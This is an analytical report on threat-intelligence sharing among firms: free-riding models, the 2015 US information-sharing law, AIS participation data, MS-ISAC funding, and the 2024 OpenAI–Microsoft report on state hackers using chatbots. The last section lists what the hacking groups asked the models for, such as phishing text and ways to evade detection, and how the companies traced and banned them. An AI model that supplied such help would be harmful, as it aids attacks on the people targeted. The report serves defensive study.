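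Firms may have another reason to share if an attack on one can spread to the other. *Information sharing among firms and cyber attacks* (Hausken, 2007) found that sharing increases with this interdependence, and gave US telecommunications as an example. It also found that firms share most when attacks are moderate, and less when they are very weak or very strong.

Attackers face a similar choice. Ghose and Hausken (2006), in *A Strategic Analysis of Information Sharing Among Cyber Attackers*, modelled two hackers targeting the same firm's assets. Each hesitates to share information that would help the other take more of them, but neither has to worry about leaks, because leaks harm the firm instead.

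### Membership fees and an insurance proposal

In these models the center mostly passes information along. Liu and colleagues added a membership fee to the model and studied how different ways of charging it would affect sharing. Each firm splits a fixed security budget between technology and the fee. A firm's information helps protect every member, but disclosing it damages the firm's reputation.

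| How the center charges | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Membership is free | One firm shares and the rest free-ride, or nobody shares |
| The fee rises with a firm's assets | The same, but the sharer may not be the firm with most to gain |
| The fee rises with the information a firm requests | Nobody shares |

When membership is free, the firm that shares is the one with the most assets to protect relative to the harm from disclosure. The others can rely on it because they receive the same information whether or not they contribute. If the fee rises with assets, larger firms pay more but also receive more, so they have less reason to contribute.

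The "no sharing" result for the last rule depends on the assumption that the price of full access rises in proportion to the total information members have contributed. A dollar then buys the same amount of information however much the center holds, so a firm that contributes gets no extra protection and still suffers damage to its reputation.

FS-ISAC's fees did not work like this. Its top fee barely changed between 2004 and 2014, while its membership grew. The "no sharing" result therefore has little bearing on FS-ISAC, and the free-riding results for free and asset-based membership are more relevant.

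Liu and colleagues propose replacing the fee with an insurance premium equal to the average expected breach loss across all members. The center would use the premiums to compensate members that suffered breaches. A firm's premium would fall only if the group's expected losses fell, so each firm would have a reason to help the others. Small firms could pay for large firms' risks under this scheme. To offset this, large firms would pay small firms a transfer equal to half the difference between their expected losses without insurance.

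A serious weakness of the plan is that each firm would bear only 1/n of the losses that its own security prevents, where n is the number of members. In a group of 100, a firm that prevented a dollar of its own losses would save one cent on its premium. Liu and colleagues note that this multiplies the effective cost of investing in technology by n, but they don't treat it as a drawback. They argue that members would share the socially ideal amount of information, but that benefit would be worth less if the same members stopped maintaining their own defenses.

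They also simulated 100 firms over 120 months, and total losses fell over time with insurance. Losses were sometimes higher in the first few months because premiums left less money for technology. But the simulation assumed that insured firms would share and that sharing would make breaches less likely, so it shows how savings might build up but not whether insurance would persuade a reluctant firm to report.

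### A simulated group with one free-rider

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research laboratory, simulated how a sharing group might change over several years. In *Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs*, Naugle, Silva and Aamir (2017) concluded that free-riding would probably make sharing more volatile and less beneficial at first, but that the program could succeed later. *A Cognitive and Economic Decision Theory for Examining Cyber Defense Strategies* (Bier, 2014), an earlier report by the same lead author, describes the simulation in detail.

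The model has six organisations. In each one, managers consider the money that sharing saves and the potential cost of an attack. Security staff consider their workload, how useful the shared information has been, whether they trust the others and whether anyone is free-riding. Each organisation's effort is the product of the two groups' willingness. The staff's willingness starts at 0.9 out of 1 and the managers' at 0.5, so effort starts at 0.45.

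Bier then made the staff of one organisation less willing to share. When their willingness started at 0.5, the other five organisations shared noticeably less during the first year, but they put pressure on the free-rider, which gradually shared more. When it started at 0.1, the others cut their sharing sharply in the first six months. Their pressure worked until about week 40, when the free-rider found that it was sharing more than they were and cut back. The others followed, and sharing rose and fell by smaller and smaller amounts until it settled. In both cases the free-rider saved the most money.

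This is more encouraging than the results from the economic models, but the recovery is partly due to the simulation's assumptions that trust and the pool of useful information both grow the longer organisations take part. The decision rules came from interviews with experts. In an earlier simulation of two organisations, part of the same project, Bier had already found little data for checking such models. Pressure also works only if members can see who is holding back, which is difficult when alerts are anonymous, as they usually are at FS-ISAC.

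### An illustrative example: how quickly a group catches withholding

None of these models lets the group expel a free-rider. The following illustrative example does. Each of n members sends one report per period at a cost of c, and each report gives every other member a benefit of b. If a member stops sending reports, the others take T periods to catch and expel it. Until then, it still receives everyone else's reports.

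A member that keeps sharing gains (n − 1)b − c in every period. One that withholds gains the full (n − 1)b for T periods and nothing afterwards. To compare the two, let δ be the weight that a member puts on the next period relative to the current one, between 0 and 1. Sharing lasts if

δ^T ≥ c / ((n − 1)b)

In a group of six, roughly the number of leading AI developers, with b = 1 and c = 3, a member that shares gains 2 per period, and one that withholds gains 5 per period until the group expels it. For members to keep sharing, δ must be at least 0.6 if expulsion takes one period and at least about 0.77 if it takes two. The table also covers slower detection and a group of 11.

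| Periods before expulsion (T) | Lowest δ with 6 members | Lowest δ with 11 members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

In this model, slow detection of withholding makes a group harder to hold together. A larger group is easier to hold together, because an expelled member loses access to more reports. In reality, a larger group might also take longer to notice that a member has stopped sharing. But with these numbers, the group of 11 would have to take three periods to notice, compared with one for the group of six, before it became the harder one to hold together.

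How long a delay in detection the group can tolerate depends on how much weight its members give to the future. If a period is a month, a member with a δ of 0.99 would keep sharing even if the others took 50 months to detect withholding. But a member that saw a 10% chance each month of the arrangement collapsing would have a δ of about 0.9, and would withhold if detection took more than four months. Firms in a fast-changing industry, or in a group that might not last, therefore need much quicker detection.

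Real centers would find it hard to detect withholding this quickly. Every member in the example has something to report in each period, but a real firm that sends nothing may have seen nothing. FS-ISAC also makes submissions voluntary, so a silent member isn't breaking a rule. T is then infinite, and no value of δ below 1 is high enough.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes identical members, but real members differ. Suppose one has the best investigators and already knows half of what the others send, so that each report is worth only 0.5 to it. It gains 2.5 per period from their reports and spends 3 on its own. It would do better to leave, however patient it is, so the threat of expulsion would not deter it. Bier found a milder version of this problem in the simulation with two organisations. When one faced a much smaller threat, it was less keen to cooperate and their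 agreement grew much more slowly.

The example also ignores any harm from helping a rival. Suppose each report costs its sender a further h for every competitor it helps, perhaps in lost customers. The condition becomes

δ^T ≥ c / ((n − 1)b) + h/b

With six members and an h of 0.2, δ must be at least 0.8 if detection takes one period and about 0.89 if it takes two. With an h of 0.4, sharing can't last. Adding members spreads the cost of writing a report over more recipients but doesn't change h/b, so a group of close competitors can't solve this problem by recruiting more competitors. Gal-Or and Ghose would reply that h can be negative, because a stronger rival charges higher prices, but this again depends on customers rewarding the firms for sharing.

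Finally, the example measures the number of reports but not their quality. A member could send a list of stale internet addresses every month with little effort and never be expelled. The other models have a similar gap. Ghose and Hausken note that they treat information as a single quantity, although in practice it comes in many kinds. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that firms tell the truth, but cite earlier work on trade associations in which firms had reason to mislead competitors about their costs.

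Good reports can help keep a group together. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Incentives and Barriers*, a paper from MIT, identifies reciprocity and reliable, relevant information as incentives that discourage free-riding. However, someone has to judge whether the reports are reliable and relevant. The chemical industry's sharing network set standards for verifying what its members sent. FS-ISAC's staff also assess submissions, but recipients don't have to give feedback, so the staff may not learn which members' reports were useful.

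## 2015 to 2026: Legal protection, automated sharing and measured participation

In December 2015, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (the 2015 Act) to make sharing threat intelligence less risky for companies. The Act gives legal protection to firms that share it with each other or with the government. It also required the Department of Homeland Security to build a system that could accept their reports in real time. The department's inspector general has published yearly counts of the system's users and of what they shared, and nobody had such counts for the early sharing centers.

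### What the 2015 Act protects

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) describes the two kinds of information the Act covers. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to identify or describe things such as a security flaw, a way of exploiting one, a trick that gets an authorised user to let an attacker in, the channel through which an attacker controls a machine, or the harm an attack caused. This is broader than the usual technical meaning of "indicator" because it includes methods as well as traces. A "defensive measure" is a device, technique or procedure that detects, prevents or reduces a threat. Measures that damage someone else's system without consent don't qualify, so the Act doesn't protect a bank that hacks its attackers in return. Congress has since moved these definitions to another section of the U.S. Code.

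Under the 2020 wording, an action that only breaks a consumer service's terms is not a cybersecurity threat. This is one reason the Act may not cover everything an AI developer might want to share.

The bank that received an e-mail from a fake payroll company could share the internet address that the malicious program contacted and a description of how the e-mail fooled its staff. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, it must first remove anything that it knows identifies a specific person and that isn't directly related to the threat. It would have to remove the name of the clerk who opened the attachment but could keep the gang's e-mail address. The bank can check by hand or with software. The duty depends on what the bank knows when it shares, so it probably wouldn't lose the Act's protection over an honest oversight.

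The Act's main protections address the three legal worries that the sharing centers had described to GAO a decade earlier:

| Worry | Protection |
|---|---|
| Someone might sue the company that shares | Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving information in line with the Act |
| Exchanges between competitors might break antitrust law | Private firms may exchange indicators, defensive measures and help with an attack for cybersecurity purposes, with some exceptions |
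| The public might obtain reports from the government | The information is exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws |

The U.S. Code protects a firm from lawsuits for sharing threat information with the government only if the firm uses Homeland Security's own process, with a few exceptions such as talking to its regulator about a threat. A bank can still report a crime to the FBI, but it may not have the same immunity for that report.

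Agencies may not use what a firm shares to regulate its lawful activities, although the information can inform new cybersecurity rules. Agencies may also use it to prosecute certain crimes, including fraud, identity theft and espionage. These limits would therefore have only partly addressed the worry some banks had in 1999 about accidentally reporting to law enforcement.

Recipients must also obey any lawful restrictions that the sender places on the information. This requirement could matter to close competitors because it gives a condition such as "for defensive use only" more force than a Traffic Light Protocol label alone.

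However, the Act does little about free-riding. It creates no duty to share, and a firm that does share gains no right to similar information in return. It also protects firms that receive information, so a firm can read everything and send nothing without legal risk. In the earlier example of a group that expels free-riders, the Act would make reporting easier but wouldn't help members notice who had stopped.

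In 2022, Congress passed a law that requires certain organisations to tell the government about cyber incidents and ransom payments. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) contrasts this law with the 2015 Act. Information reported under the 2022 law goes only from industry to government and concerns attacks that have already happened. The report adds that Congress could require some companies, such as security firms or cloud providers, to share threat information under the 2015 Act.

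### How Automated Indicator Sharing works

CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, has run the department's real-time system, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), since 2016. AIS is free and voluntary, and it lets computers exchange indicators without an analyst reading each one.

To join, the bank would sign the terms of use and set up a server connected to its security equipment. It could then submit the malicious address in STIX, a standard format for describing threats. CISA's software checks each submission for personal information and sends anything doubtful to a person for review. CISA hides the bank's identity from other participants and adds a score they can use to filter out weak indicators. The address then goes to the other participants' servers, and their equipment can block it.

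Participants receive different collections of indicators: one for federal agencies, one for everybody, and one for non-federal organisations that have signed a further agreement with CISA. CISA also adds indicators from classified sources after removing the sensitive details.

AIS is faster than an FS-ISAC alert but lacks that center's calls, chat and conferences. The bank would receive addresses from strangers, often with little explanation. That may be enough to block an address automatically, but it gives analysts few of the personal contacts that seem to have helped banks during the 2012 and 2013 attacks.

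### Participation in AIS, year by year

The counts below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General. The last column includes defensive measures as well as indicators.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Items shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | – |
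| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

Participation halved in 2021 and was still 65% below its peak in 2024. The 2015 Act was in force throughout, so legal protection was not enough to keep participants. The table includes only direct connections, but ISACs and some commercial products pass AIS indicators on to other organisations, and some participants that left may still have received them this way.

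The number of items shared depended much more on who took part than on how many did. From 2020 to 2021, the number of participants fell by 154 but the number of items fell by only 18%, which suggests that most of those that left had contributed little. In 2022, there were just 15 fewer participants, but the number of items fell by 92% after a single federal partner, which had been sharing about nine million items, stopped. In an earlier review, the inspector general attributed this to "unspecified security concerns", according to the news site The Record.

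The recovery in 2024 also came mainly from one source, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and shares indicators from its own customers. It supplied 89% of the collection open to everyone and 83% of the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million items, so these are probably the same items counted twice in the total of 10.3 million. Without this platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, compared with 1.05 million in 2023.

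These figures don't show how many participants contributed nothing, and the closest evidence is about federal bodies. In 2024, 18 agencies and three parts of Homeland Security were directly connected to receive indicators, but CISA officials named only four federal bodies that had shared any: the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency, and Customs and Border Protection. Most federal participants therefore seem to have received indicators without sharing any. Because these public agencies have no competitors, rivalry can't be the only reason organisations withhold information.

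The feed carried millions of items, but the federal and private organisations interviewed for DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022), which covered 2019 and 2020, reported that most indicators came with too little context to act on. The inspector general had found the same problem in 2017 and 2018. It also couldn't verify CISA's figures for the growth in indicators between 2019 and 2020, so the jump in the table for those years may not be reliable.

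### Why participants left

DHS OIG mainly blames weak recruitment. CISA had no strategy for attracting and keeping organisations that would supply data, and began to develop one only in September 2024. But participation had tripled between 2016 and 2020, apparently without such a strategy, so the lack of one can't easily explain why so many participants later left.

CISA officials described other problems that seem at least as important. Many security products didn't support the latest version of the feed's format, so recipients struggled to load the indicators into their tools. Recipients could cope with the volume but couldn't easily pick out what was relevant to their industry. Some preferred smaller sets of indicators chosen for their sector, which an ISAC can offer and AIS does not.

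Some federal agencies didn't contribute because they were unwilling to spend staff time preparing information for outsiders, and others because they thought they had nothing of unique value to send. Some would share with other agencies but not with the public collection.

The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views on AIS, and only ten replied, all of them private organisations. Those ten found AIS useful, but their answers are weak evidence of what participants in general thought, because organisations that ignore the feed would probably not have replied.

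AIS cost CISA about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 direct participants in 2024. The cost per organisation would be lower if indirect recipients were included. In 2025, CISA told the inspector general that it had no near-term plan to close AIS, even if the 2015 Act expired. It planned to finish weighing the system's costs and benefits by June 2026.

### What measurements of shared intelligence show

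*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the threat indicators that two leading companies sold to their customers. The two companies' indicators had almost no overlap with each other or with four large open feeds. Even for 22 threat actors that both companies claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. When an indicator appeared in both companies' feeds, the second company had it an average of about a month after the first.

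The low overlap strengthens the case for pooling intelligence, but it also means that an organisation can pay for an expensive feed or join a large center and still miss most of the attacker's traces.

Customers seemed less troubled by this than one might expect. Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence, and found that they cared more about saving analysts' time than about complete coverage. This helps explain why a free feed with millions of indicators could lose participants, who have little time to sort through it.

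A second study, *Helping Hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022), followed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer community of more than 4,000 people that formed during the pandemic to share information about related attacks. The coalition published a free public blocklist of malicious internet domains. The study found that the list mostly repeated existing industry sources, and that only 1.4% to 3.6% of its domains were related to COVID-19.

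The community's quality check was largely responsible. It tested domains with VirusTotal, a service that shows whether various security products flag a file or website as malicious, and set a high threshold for adding a domain. This kept false alarms low but also rejected many of the domains that members submitted. Such a test tends to reject the newest threats because other products may not have detected them yet.

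The COVID-19 domains that the community did publish were more valuable. Existing abuse-detection systems had already identified 25.1% of them when they were added to the list, compared with 58.4% of the list as a whole. Volunteers could therefore find threats that established systems had missed, at least on a subject they were all watching. The high membership figure was a poor measure of this contribution, which depended on how many new domains members found and how many of those the community published.

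### MS-ISAC after federal funding

The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), the center for state and local governments, was one of the most widely used sharing centers. More than 18,500 government bodies used its free services, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). That is more than twice the membership FS-ISAC reported in 2010. But the federal government was covering much of the cost.

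In March 2025, CISA cut $10 million from MS-ISAC, about half of the center's budget. The rest of the federal money ended that September, when CISA's agreement expired with the center's parent organisation, the non-profit Center for Internet Security. CISA switched to offering local governments grants, free tools and direct help (StateScoop, *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot*, 2026).

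MS-ISAC began charging for membership on June 23, 2025, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Quarterly Summer 2026* (2026). When the federal money later ran out, its parent agreed to keep services going at a cost of about $1 million a month. Carlos Kizzee, a senior vice president at MS-ISAC, told county officials in October 2026 that stopping the services would have harmed many governments. He also argued that charging members had helped the center fit its services to their needs.

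Sixteen states had bought statewide memberships by November 2026. Each membership covers every level of government in the state, so together they could include thousands of the towns, counties and schools that used the center when it was free. A town covered this way keeps its access to alerts but gains no new reason to send reports, as with the licences that FS-ISAC sold to trade associations.

Small governments may struggle to pay for membership or use it. In a 2024 survey that StateScoop cites, 80% of local government respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. A city office with one technology worker may have little time to read alerts, let alone write them.

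Federal rules made the change harder. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs cybersecurity grants for state and local governments, at first barred them from spending the money on MS-ISAC services. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) reports that FEMA relaxed this in the summer of 2026. Grants could then pay for individual services, but still not for a membership fee that bundled several services, because FEMA couldn't judge whether the price was reasonable. *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, an undated announcement by MS-ISAC's parent, the Center for Internet Security, presents grants as available for membership too, so FEMA may have changed its position again.

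Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill to restore the center's federal funding, as GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) reported in June.

MS-ISAC's experience is a useful test of the remedies that earlier centers tried. Free membership brought in many small organisations that might never have paid, but it left the center dependent on a single funder. Counts of each member's reports could show whether the members who valued the center enough to pay when it introduced fees were also the ones who contributed.

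### The 2015 Act's lapses and renewals

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years and has struggled to renew it. *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), a note by the US law firm DWT, gives the dates of two lapses, the first lasting six weeks and the second several days.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The Act expired during a government shutdown |
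| November 12, 2025 | Congress renewed it until January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | It expired again |
| February 3, 2026 | President Trump signed a renewal until September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026 |

The stopgap funding bill extended the law temporarily, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The February renewal also applied retroactively from September 30, 2025, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that had shared information during the first lapse therefore regained their protection. But they couldn't have counted on this when deciding whether to share, and a cautious lawyer would probably have advised waiting.

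The main obstacle to a longer renewal has been Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any long-term renewal to include an amendment that would "prevent the government from trying to restrict speech", as quoted in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He is angry about past efforts by the agency CISA to influence how social media companies handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election, but he does not object to companies sharing threat intelligence.

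The agency and the Act share initials, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of conflating them. Paul could reply that he simply has more influence over a bill that others badly want to pass. The Biden administration denied that the agency's work had restricted free speech.

Support for renewal is otherwise broad. Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend the Act through fiscal 2035, and a House committee voted unanimously for a similar extension. Trump administration officials have also asked Congress for a straightforward renewal. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked congressional negotiators in November to put a ten-year extension into the annual defense bill. The House version of the bill included one, but the Senate version did not.

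The Act was still in force on December 8, 2026, three days before it was due to expire. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that House members introduced a bill that day to fund the government through March 19, 2027, and extend the Act for another short period. Congress had not yet passed the bill. A longer renewal may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul loses the chair. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to replace him, co-sponsored Peters's original bill for a ten-year extension.

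### Whether sharing fell during the lapses

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much companies shared before, during and after the lapses. During the first lapse, Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* warned that legal and reputational risks had increased, particularly for companies sharing with each other. The Congressional Research Service thought that if the Act expired, firms might become less willing to share, and the market for some cybersecurity services might even collapse.

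The best available evidence is the impression of Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. This seems plausible, because firms that already share have contracts, habits and trusted contacts, while a newcomer has to persuade its lawyers first. But Daniel mostly sees companies that have already joined a sharing group, so he is less able to notice those that stayed away.

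Even good counts would be hard to interpret, because the first lapse coincided with a government shutdown and CISA was losing staff and money over the same period. Daniel had noticed fewer alerts from the agency and blamed those cuts. If companies also sent fewer reports in October 2025, they might have feared lawsuits or doubted that anyone at CISA would act on what they sent. Comparing AIS with exchanges inside private groups could help separate these explanations, since the lapse removed legal protection from both but the shutdown would have affected AIS more directly.

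The inspector general's published counts end in 2024, before the first lapse. The 2015 Act required inspectors general to report on sharing every two years, but only until September 30, 2025. Unless the renewals extended that requirement, the counts may stop just before the period when they would be most useful.

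## February 2024: The joint report by OpenAI and Microsoft

On February 14, 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that hackers linked to four governments had been using their AI models, and that they had shut the hackers out. OpenAI's post, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), has one sentence on what each of five groups did, while Microsoft's post, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), profiles the groups at length. Security officials had warned of this kind of misuse for about a year but had given few specifics. Satter's Reuters story, *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran*, quotes Bob Rotsted, who led work on cybersecurity threats at OpenAI. He thought this was one of the first times, and perhaps the first, that an AI company had publicly discussed how attackers used the technology.

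### What the five groups asked for

Microsoft names hacking groups after weather, and the second word of the name indicates the country: Blizzard for Russia, Sleet for North Korea, Sandstorm for Iran and Typhoon for China. Other security firms have their own names for the same or overlapping groups.

| Group | Linked to | Other names | What it asked the models about or for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | APT28, Fancy Bear | Satellite communications and radar; basic scripts |
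| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima | Experts on North Korea; text for phishing emails; known software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten | Phishing emails; code; ways to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Aquatic Panda, RedHotel | Companies and security tools; scripts; text for phishing emails |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | APT4, Maverick Panda | Intelligence agencies and notable people; translations; coding errors; ways to hide a running program |

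Some of the requests matched what the groups were already doing. Emerald Sleet had spent 2023 impersonating universities and charities to get experts on North Korea to share their views. It used the models to find such experts and draft text probably meant for them. Crimson Sandstorm posed as an international development agency in one email, and in another tried to lure prominent feminists to a website on feminism that it had built. Microsoft thought that Forest Blizzard's questions about satellites and radar might relate to the war in Ukraine.

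Salmon Typhoon was more tentative, and Microsoft compared its questions to search engine queries. When the group asked for code that looked malicious, the model refused.

Most of the requests would have seemed ordinary from anyone else. Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice president, told Reuters, "We really saw them just using this technology like any other user." A developer has no reason to close an account over a question about radar imaging unless it knows that the question comes from Russian military intelligence. The user's identity was therefore the most useful threat intelligence in these cases.

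### How the companies found the accounts

Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors at the time, including 160 state-backed groups and 50 ransomware gangs, by matching the online identities and servers that each one used. It identified the five groups in the report because the activity came from infrastructure it already associated with them. Microsoft shared this information with OpenAI, which looked for misuse of its own platform. OpenAI held the accounts, so it could examine what the groups had typed and end their access.

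Neither company could easily have done this alone. OpenAI would have seen a customer who wanted to understand radar and fix a script. Microsoft might have seen one of Forest Blizzard's servers connect to ChatGPT, but it would not have seen the conversation.

Neither post explains how the companies matched a group to an account. An internet address that appeared in both companies' records, or an email address used at sign-up, could have been enough. Defense One's *As adversaries harness AI, tech firms peer through chat logs* (2024) quotes Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy, as saying that the company focused on "known malicious identities, attributes and infrastructure". This is consistent with either method, but it suggests that a group that signed up from a new internet address with a new identity might have escaped notice.

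It is also unclear what OpenAI sent back. Microsoft's profiles describe the groups' requests in more detail than OpenAI's post does. Microsoft also writes that it itself observed Salmon Typhoon's requests for malicious code. Microsoft may have seen these requests on its own AI services, or OpenAI may have passed them on.

Burt and Rotsted declined to tell Reuters how many accounts they had suspended or how much the groups had used the models. The posts also give few dates and don't indicate how confident the companies were that each account belonged to the group they named. OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted five groups, but Microsoft called its profiles a sample of the activity it had observed, so more groups may have been involved.

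### Microsoft's promise to notify other AI providers

Microsoft announced four principles alongside its findings. It would disrupt the use of its AI services by state-backed hackers and manipulation campaigns, and by the criminal syndicates it tracked. It would notify other AI providers when it saw these actors using their services. It would also regularly exchange information with others about such use and, "as appropriate", tell the public what it had found and done.

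The first principle is stricter than ordinary terms of service. Burt told Reuters that Microsoft didn't want known threat actors to have the technology, whether or not they had broken a law or a rule. But the ban didn't cover Bing, Microsoft's search engine, so Salmon Typhoon could still have looked up intelligence agencies there.

The second principle comes closest to the message Developer A could have sent to Developer B about the invoice gang. Microsoft promised to notify the provider promptly and share relevant data, so that the provider could check the finding and act under its own policies. Microsoft set no deadline and asked for nothing in return, so the promise also covered providers that never shared information themselves.

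Microsoft had reasons to make such a one-sided promise. It already tracks these groups for its security business, so sending an extra notice takes little work. Its customers also include many companies that buy security products, the kind of buyers that Gal-Or and Ghose discussed.

OpenAI made looser commitments. It said it would regularly exchange information with industry partners about state-affiliated groups' use of AI and inform the public "when warranted", but did not promise to warn specific developers about specific groups.

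### Adding AI to the catalogues of attacks

Microsoft also wanted defenders to describe AI-assisted methods in the same terms, and was working with MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation that maintains two public catalogues. ATT&CK lists attackers' methods, based on real-world observations (MITRE, 2026). ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, as Cunningham and Dotter explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026).

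Microsoft proposed nine categories, such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance" and "LLM-supported social engineering" (an LLM is a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT). Four of the nine, including using a model to get around security features such as two-factor authentication, don't appear in any of the five profiles. Microsoft explained that it had included other potential misuse. But two labels that do appear in the profiles, for translating technical material and for refining commands on a system, are missing from what Microsoft called the full list.

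MITRE initially took a simpler approach. The next version of ATT&CK, released on April 23, 2024, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2024), covered attackers' use of AI tools in a single new entry that cited both companies' posts. One entry seems reasonable, because a phishing email written by a model is still a phishing email, and the recipient may not be able to tell. MITRE now warns that much of this activity happens where the target organisation can't see it. A bank can therefore do little with Microsoft's categories, while an AI developer could use them to compare cases with other developers.

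Microsoft's approach has since become more common. OpenAI used similar labels in a later misuse report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists further AI-related techniques among the additions to ATT&CK that October.

### The finding that AI gave attackers little help

In early 2024, both companies believed that their models helped attackers only slightly. OpenAI wrote that the groups' activities were consistent with earlier tests by the company and outside experts, which had found that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks beyond what public non-AI tools already allowed. Microsoft had found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored closely, and no particularly novel methods. It expected this to change. In TechTarget's *Microsoft, OpenAI warn nation-state hackers are abusing LLMs*, the company described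 AI that speeds up and scales attacks as "something we see on the horizon."

Later reports have made this finding outdated. For example, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes a North Korean group using AI agents to create fake company websites, set up servers and test malicious software.

Even at the time, the evidence supported only a narrow conclusion, because the companies mostly couldn't tell whether the groups' attacks worked and examined only their own models. CyberScoop's *State-backed hackers are experimenting with OpenAI models* points out that the same groups were probably also trying open models, which are harder to monitor. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in finding its product of little use to spies, though Microsoft's account of the requests supports that finding.

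### Partners more than rivals

The report is weak evidence about whether rival AI developers will share threat intelligence, because Microsoft and OpenAI were closely tied. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to *Nation-State Hackers Use AI to Boost Cyber Operations* (Pashankar, 2024). OpenAI also relied heavily on Microsoft's computers to train its models, and Microsoft sold products built on those models. The two companies competed for some chatbot users, but a scandal at OpenAI would also have hurt Microsoft, which gave protecting "our mutual customers" as one reason for sharing.

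Microsoft gained when OpenAI became safer, so the harm from helping a competitor, h in the earlier example, was probably negative for Microsoft. Two developers with no stake in each other can't count on such a gain.

The partners also had different information to offer, because Microsoft knew who the attackers were and OpenAI knew what they were asking. Anthropic and OpenAI would divide the work less naturally, since both mainly see their own accounts and neither can see attacks on other companies' computers the way Microsoft can. They could still exchange account details, but each would be giving the other the same kind of information it gathers itself.

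The report contains no example of Microsoft notifying a developer it had no stake in, such as Anthropic, which would have been a better test. Bajak (2024) notes in an Associated Press story, *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, that all the cases involved models the partners owned. Sharing between two partners also misses what a group does elsewhere. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) that when attackers use several companies' models, investigators at any one of them get "just a glimpse".

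Other developers could not work out from the public posts alone which of their own accounts to close. The posts identify the threat actors and broadly describe their methods, but include no internet addresses, email addresses or other account details. A developer that already had files on Fancy Bear could find them using Microsoft's list of alternative names, then check the addresses in them against its own users. A developer without such files would have learned only general information, such as that Russian military intelligence was interested in radar. The partners may have sent indicators to other companies privately, but they did not say so.

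### Objections and the case for publishing

The first objection was about privacy. In *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools*, Schneier (2024) argued that the companies could only have known what the hackers were doing by spying on chatbot sessions. Readers of his blog replied that the companies might have identified the groups by other means first. Microsoft's account supports this, because its investigation started from infrastructure it already knew. But someone still had to examine the conversations to describe them, and Defense One reports that the companies analysed the accounts' chat histories.

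Others objected that calling this "spying" was unfair, since everyone expects cloud companies to monitor their services. Schneier and Barath Raghavan answered in a June 2024 essay, *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, that such expectations are a poor standard because people get used to having less and less privacy.

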